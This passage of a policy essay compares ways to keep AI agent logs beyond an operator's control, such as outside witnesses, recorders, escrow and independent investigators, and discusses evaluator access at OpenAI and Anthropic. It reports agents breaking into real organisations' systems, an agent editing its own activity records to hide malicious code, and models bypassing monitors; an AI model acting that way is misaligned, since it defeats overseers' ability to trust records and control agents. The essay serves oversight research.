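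A trust for agent logs would also have to decide whose interests count. If its duty is to users, it may resist a claim from someone harmed by a user's agent, such as the timber supplier. It would need funding from outside the operators, and its store of private conversations would be at least as tempting to thieves as an operator's. A court could order the trust to hand over 20 million conversations, as one ordered OpenAI to do, but the trustees would have a duty to speak for the users, whom the judge in OpenAI's case kept out of the proceedings.

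## Which arrangements combine outside checks with one answerable party?

The timber supplier wants a single company it can sue, and evidence which that company can't alter. Five designs could provide both. In each, the furniture maker answers for its agent, and an outsider holds or can obtain evidence that could contradict the furniture maker's account. The furniture maker would escape this check if it could replace the outsider at will, so each design includes the terms of the outsider's appointment. No law or standard prescribes the terms below, but they would make dismissing the outsider slow or public.

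| Design | Who appoints the outside party | Who pays | Who can dismiss it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Operator's log with an outside witness | The operator, from a list its bank accepts | The operator, a year in advance | The operator, after 90 days' notice to the bank |
| Recorder run by an independent firm | The operator's insurer | The operator, through its premium | The insurer |
| Separate records, one lead operator | The contract, which names an arbitrator | Each company for its own records; all share the arbitrator's fee | All the companies together |
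| Sealed copies in escrow | The operator and its main trading partners | The operator, in advance | Both sides together |
| Standing right for an investigator | A public authority | All large operators, through a levy | The authority, for misconduct only |

### A witness or a recorder

The witness is the cheapest of the five. Every five minutes, the furniture maker's software sends the log's length and root to a witness firm, which signs and stores them. A year's 105,120 fingerprints take up about 10 megabytes at 100 bytes each. The contract requires the witness to warn the bank if no fingerprints arrive for an hour, and the bank then blocks the agent's payments until the fingerprints resume. Without that clause, the furniture maker could stop sending fingerprints and face no penalty.

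The company could change entries while the witness is down, and a corrupt witness could sign two versions of the log. A second witness protects against both problems, unless it fails at the same time or joins in the fraud.

With an independent recorder, all the agent's messages pass through a gateway run by a recording firm, which stores a copy of each one before sending it on. Dai and colleagues caught nearly all falsified logs with a second record of this kind, though they ran the recorder themselves.

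Even if the gateway works 99.9% of the time, it will be down for almost nine hours a year. The contract should let the agent collect quotes during those hours but not order or pay. The furniture maker might also try to bypass the gateway with some messages. The bank can prevent this for payments by accepting only those with the recorder's signature, but an ordinary email would get through. The insurer should choose the recorder, because if the recorder colludes with the company, nobody else can contradict a false version of the buyer's instruction.

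Outside firms also make mistakes. Transformer's *What the latest rogue AI incidents should teach us* reports that Irregular, which tests models for OpenAI and Anthropic, mistakenly gave the models internet access, and they got into real organisations' systems. METR (2026) reports that attackers stole one of its keys to public AI models through a researcher's dashboard that had silently stopped checking logins. METR believes the attackers reached no confidential data, although they could in principle have accessed some sensitive model output. A firm that kept records on thousands of companies would be a much more attractive target.

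### One lead operator for several sets of records

Under this design, the furniture maker, the logistics firm, the supplier and the bank each keep their own records under the shared identifier restock-1187. The furniture maker signs as lead operator. It pays anyone harmed by the job and then recovers what it can from the others, with an arbitrator deciding their shares. All four agree to keep their records for three years and produce them within ten working days.

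The outside checks come from the other participants, and each may have its own interest in the result. If the furniture maker and the logistics firm collude, they can change their own records but not the bank's. If the logistics firm loses its records or refuses to produce them, the arbitrator presumes they would have counted against it. The victim doesn't have to wait for that ruling but needs the lead operator to be solvent, so the contract should require insurance.

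A lead operator also needs some power over the job. Reid and colleagues observe that when several organisations share an environment, each loses the ability to control the whole system alone. The contract could let the furniture maker suspend the identifier and require every participant to refuse requests that carry it. The logistics firm's agent could then no longer book lorries for restock-1187, but it could keep working for other customers.

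### Sealed copies in escrow

In escrow, a third party holds something and releases it only on agreed conditions. Software customers already use it to get a supplier's source code if the supplier goes bankrupt. For agent logs, the furniture maker would encrypt each job's records under a separate key and deposit them every hour. The company, its auditor and a notary chosen by its trading partners would each hold a share of the keys, and any two could open a file. The escrow firm would hold no share, so it couldn't read what it stored. It would release a job's file if:

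- a court or regulator ordered it
- a participant in the job made a written claim for more than €10,000
- the furniture maker went bankrupt
- the furniture maker needed the file to defend itself

The auditor and the notary can open a file even if the furniture maker refuses. Any two key-holders who collude with the escrow firm can read the furniture maker's secrets, but they can't change a deposit whose fingerprint a witness already holds. A second firm should store a copy in case the escrow firm loses the files.

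A company could deposit empty or unreadable files for months without anyone noticing. To catch this, the auditor and the notary could open a random sample every quarter. If 5% of the files were bad, a sample of 20 would have a 64% chance of including at least one, and a sample of 60 would have a 95% chance. Each test exposes some confidential records, so the company has a fair reason to want a small sample.

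### An investigator with a right to enter

In the remaining design, the operator keeps the records until something goes wrong. An independent investigator can then enter, halt all deletion, search the systems, question staff in private and take copies away, much as air accident investigators take control of flight recorders. The law would have to define what triggers an investigation, such as an agent entering another organisation's systems without permission or a loss above €1 million, neither of which would cover the timber order.

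If the operator refuses to cooperate, a court can fine it for each day of delay or order it to suspend its agents. Investigators might go easy on a company they hope to work for, so the law could bar them from working in the industry for two years after they leave their posts. An investigation could also fail because the evidence is gone before the investigator arrives.

The government could abolish the investigator. In January 2025, the Trump administration cut the Cyber Safety Review Board, which investigated major cybersecurity threats, according to Mother Jones' *Rest assured* (2026). Funding the investigator through a levy set by statute instead of an annual budget would make it harder to close, but a legislature could still repeal the levy.

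### METR's proposals of July and October

METR has asked companies, not legislators, for something close to this right. According to its *Updates*, METR published *How independent researchers could investigate AI propensities after misalignment incidents* on 28 July, a week after OpenAI disclosed its role in the Hugging Face intrusion. METR wants companies to log misalignment incidents systematically and let independent researchers lead investigations of the worst ones, or at least review those investigations in depth.

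The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations* describes two sets of questions. One covers what happened: which models took part, which safeguards were active, how the agents' reasoning developed, and whether they deceived people or worked together. The other covers why it happened, including whether particular training runs rewarded the behaviour, and whether the developer's planned fix would work.

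| Access METR asks for | What it could show |
|---|---|
| Complete transcripts, or the environments needed to reconstruct an incident | What the agents did, in what order |
| The ability to run every model involved | Whether the behaviour recurs in similar situations |
| Interviews with staff | What people knew and decided |
| Automated searches of training data | How often similar incidents occurred in training |
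| Retraining with some data removed, for the most thorough inquiries | Whether that data caused the behaviour |

Investigators need computing power because they may have to run a model many times to see rare behaviour. If a model misbehaves in 2% of similar situations, an investigator needs about 150 runs for a 95% chance of seeing the misbehaviour at least once. METR accepts that a full investigation could take weeks or months and suggests narrower early ones to establish basic facts. In August, OpenAI's restrictions prevented METR's team from running the main model at all.

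On 14 October, METR proposed terms for outside assessments. It asked developers to allow private staff interviews and timely publication, and to be open about redactions and limits on access, according to NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push*, which carries a Reuters report. Private interviews could reveal facts that no log records, such as an engineer's spoken warning.

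Anthropic announced new terms the next day, which give six METR employees office space, company hardware and roughly the same access as Anthropic's own risk assessors. Anthropic can't veto their findings, but it can require narrow redactions, which METR may criticise publicly without revealing the withheld text. METR had worked under much weaker terms for a review it published on 20 October. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) relied only on the company's internal report. Anthropic could have vetoed the review or redacted any part of it, but did neither.

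OpenAI signed agreements with METR and three other assessors on 16 November. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, thezvi reports that one of the assessors, Apollo Research, will have six people inside the company for four months. Apollo can publish what employees tell it only if OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo establishes it independently. If OpenAI declines to confirm something, Apollo can say that it declined. In the same post, thezvi welcomes the agreements but argues that they fall short of the employee-level access that Sam Altman promised in September.

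None of these terms appears to give the evaluators custody of the records. Evaluators can read them, but the company can still delete them afterwards under its own rules. An evaluator could keep a fingerprint of each dataset it read, which would reveal no trade secrets but would let a later investigator check whether the company had kept the same data.

### Why developers limit access

Developers give three main reasons for limiting outsiders' access: security, trade secrets and users' privacy. Anthropic argues that some information would help malicious actors, and that details of training and computing power are commercially sensitive, according to Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic*. Anthropic withholds the design of its models from METR because evaluators may also work for competitors. It also withholds customer data.

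METR's stolen key shows that security is a serious concern, but that concern mainly justifies controlling where people read the records. In a separate test of OpenAI's monitoring, researchers from METR and Redwood used OpenAI devices that never left the building, according to CNA's *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review*. They also could not independently disclose what OpenAI had redacted, but keeping the devices on site doesn't require that restriction.

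Trade secrets are harder to handle, because the same detail can be valuable to a rival and essential for judging a risk. A person familiar with the negotiations told Reuters that trade secrets were a key sticking point. Anthropic handles this by agreeing on narrow categories of redaction in advance and keeping the METR team's work separate from METR colleagues on other Anthropic projects. This protects the company well, but readers still can't judge the evidence behind a redacted passage.

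The privacy argument is strong for customers' conversations but weak for a company's internal tests, where most of the agents in the known 2026 incidents were running. When customers are involved, an investigator could open only the logs of the disputed jobs, as in the escrow design.

Developers also choose their examiners and sometimes pay them. The Tom's Guide article *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* reports that Anthropic will fund an evaluation by Accenture, a consulting firm with which it already runs a joint business group. In an open letter, a group of evaluators objected to anyone assessing a lab with which they have significant commercial ties. METR avoids part of this problem by taking no payment for its assessments.

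Anthropic compares its embedded evaluators to the examiners that regulators place inside large banks, but admits that the comparison is imperfect. The biggest difference is that a bank can't choose or dismiss its examiners.

### What governments and standards ask for

Singapore's media and technology regulator, IMDA, has published one of the most detailed government frameworks for agents, the *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026). It advises companies to give agents traceable identities, limit their access, and require human approval for high-stakes or irreversible actions. It warns that having many actors can diffuse accountability, so companies should define each one's responsibilities, including those of outside vendors. According to Mondaq, the framework also recommends contract terms on security, performance and data protection, and logging agents' planning and reasoning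 so that people can verify them. Version 1.5, published in May, extended the guidance to agents in physical spaces such as warehouses, according to Blockport's *Singapore tightens agentic AI guidance for physical systems*.

The framework is guidance for companies that deploy agents, and it does not appear to call for a custodian independent of the operator. A furniture maker could follow its advice on logging and still hold the only copy of the log.

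AIUC-1 is a private standard for AI agents, created by the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, which links certification to insurance. It requires companies to log what their systems do so that incidents can be investigated. Outside auditors periodically examine a company's controls for compliance but don't keep its records, and AIUC-1 doesn't appear to require an independent custodian. An insurer could require one as a condition of cover, since it would otherwise have to pay claims based on a log that its customer controls.

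In the United States, six AI and chip companies signed the Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities at the White House on 29 September. Common Dreams' *Postpone the AI Public Offerings Until Congress Acts*, an opinion article, stresses that it is voluntary and nonbinding. The signatories promised to accept independent external auditors, but companies still largely control what those auditors see. Some members of Congress want to go further, and The Indian Express' *After OpenAI’s bots went rogue, watchdogs were kept on a short leash* describes the AI Kill Switch Act, a bipartisan bill for independent oversight and a way to shut down dangerous models. Representative Suhas Subramanyam, who has asked to co-sponsor it, also wants to require companies to report incidents and containment failures.

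### The five designs against seven tests

The ratings below cover what each design adds to an ordinary log that the operator keeps. Ratings marked E rest at least partly on evidence, and those marked R rest on reasoning alone.

| Test | Witness | Recorder | Lead operator | Escrow | Investigator |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Altered records | Good after a fingerprint (E) | Good (E) | Fair, for events two parties saw (R) | Good after a deposit (R) | Poor if it arrives late (R) |
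| Missing records | Poor (E) | Good for traffic through the gateway (E) | Fair (R) | Poor (R) | Fair (E) |
| Late discovery | Poor, as it keeps no text (R) | Good while copies last (R) | Fair, up to the shortest retention period (R) | Good (R) | Poor if the data has gone (E) |
| Attribution | Poor (R) | Fair, through signed payments (R) | Good among members (R) | Poor (R) | Poor if the operator is unknown (E) |
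| Ability to stop the agent | None (R) | Good (E) | Good if all members comply (R) | None (R) | Fair, with a legal power (R) |
| Privacy | Good (R) | Poor (R) | Fair (R) | Good until opened (R) | Fair (R) |
| Cost | Low (E) | High (R) | Medium (R) | Medium (R) | Low until an incident, then high (E) |

Only ten of the 35 ratings are based on evidence, and none of that evidence comes from a trial of a whole design. The evidence on the witness and the recorder comes from small tests of PunkGo and Aegis and from experiments by Dai and colleagues. The evidence on the investigator comes from METR's work at OpenAI, the overwritten Alaska Airlines recording and the days when Hugging Face didn't know whose agents had broken in.

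Late discovery deserves extra weight because a 30-day log retention period may end before an incident is detected. According to Transformer, the test incidents that companies and the UK's AI Security Institute had disclosed by early August took at least several days, and sometimes months, to detect.

### A small firm, a bank and a frontier laboratory

The furniture maker should use a witness and accept liability in its contracts for every order placed through its account. It should also keep the text of its log for as long as a supplier could sue. A recorder would protect better against a false first entry. But if it cost €6,000 a year more and changed the outcome of one €46,400 dispute every 20 years (both invented figures), it would save only €2,320 a year on average. The firm would do better to spend some of the €6,000 on getting its bank to enforce the €5,000 limit.

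A bank should put an independent recorder on every agent that can move money. The bank may run thousands of such agents, and a customer who disputes a payment has no record of the agent's reasoning. The recorder can also block a payment, which neither a witness nor an escrow firm can do. Privacy is the main objection, so the recording equipment should stay in the bank's data centre. The outside firm should control deletion, and any change of firm should require approval from the bank's supervisor. The bank remains liable to the customer even if the recorder fails. For agents that only draft letters or summarise documents, a witness is enough.

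A frontier laboratory needs an investigator who has the right to enter and to open sealed copies of its records. The laboratory is often both operator and model provider, so there may be no second company with a copy of the agents' reasoning. The agents might also interfere with the records. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) concludes that agents inside the leading companies plausibly had the means, motive and opportunity to start small unauthorised deployments, though not to make them very robust. In one of the AI Security Institute's tests, an agent edited its earlier activity to look harmless after someone noticed its malicious code. Depositing copies outside the laboratory's systems every hour would limit how much an agent could rewrite.

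Escrow would also have helped with the Hugging Face investigation. If OpenAI had deposited its agents' transcripts from May onwards, investigators with the power to open them could have read those from the weeks before 26 June without waiting for the company to assemble a dataset. Until a law creates that power, a laboratory could grant it through a contract that lasts several years and that the laboratory cannot cancel because of an unfavourable finding.

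The shortage of investigators limits how often anyone could use the right. METR raised about $71 million in commitments in the six months to August, yet its chief executive, Beth Barnes, says it has struggled to hire enough researchers, according to Business Standard's *What is METR, the US-based nonprofit evaluating frontier AI systems?*. OpenAI and Anthropic are reportedly looking into tens of thousands of incidents in which models bypassed monitors or guardrails, most with no known harm. If one in a thousand of 20,000 incidents justified an outside inquiry, that would mean 20 investigations. METR and Redwood needed three people and most of August for one investigation.
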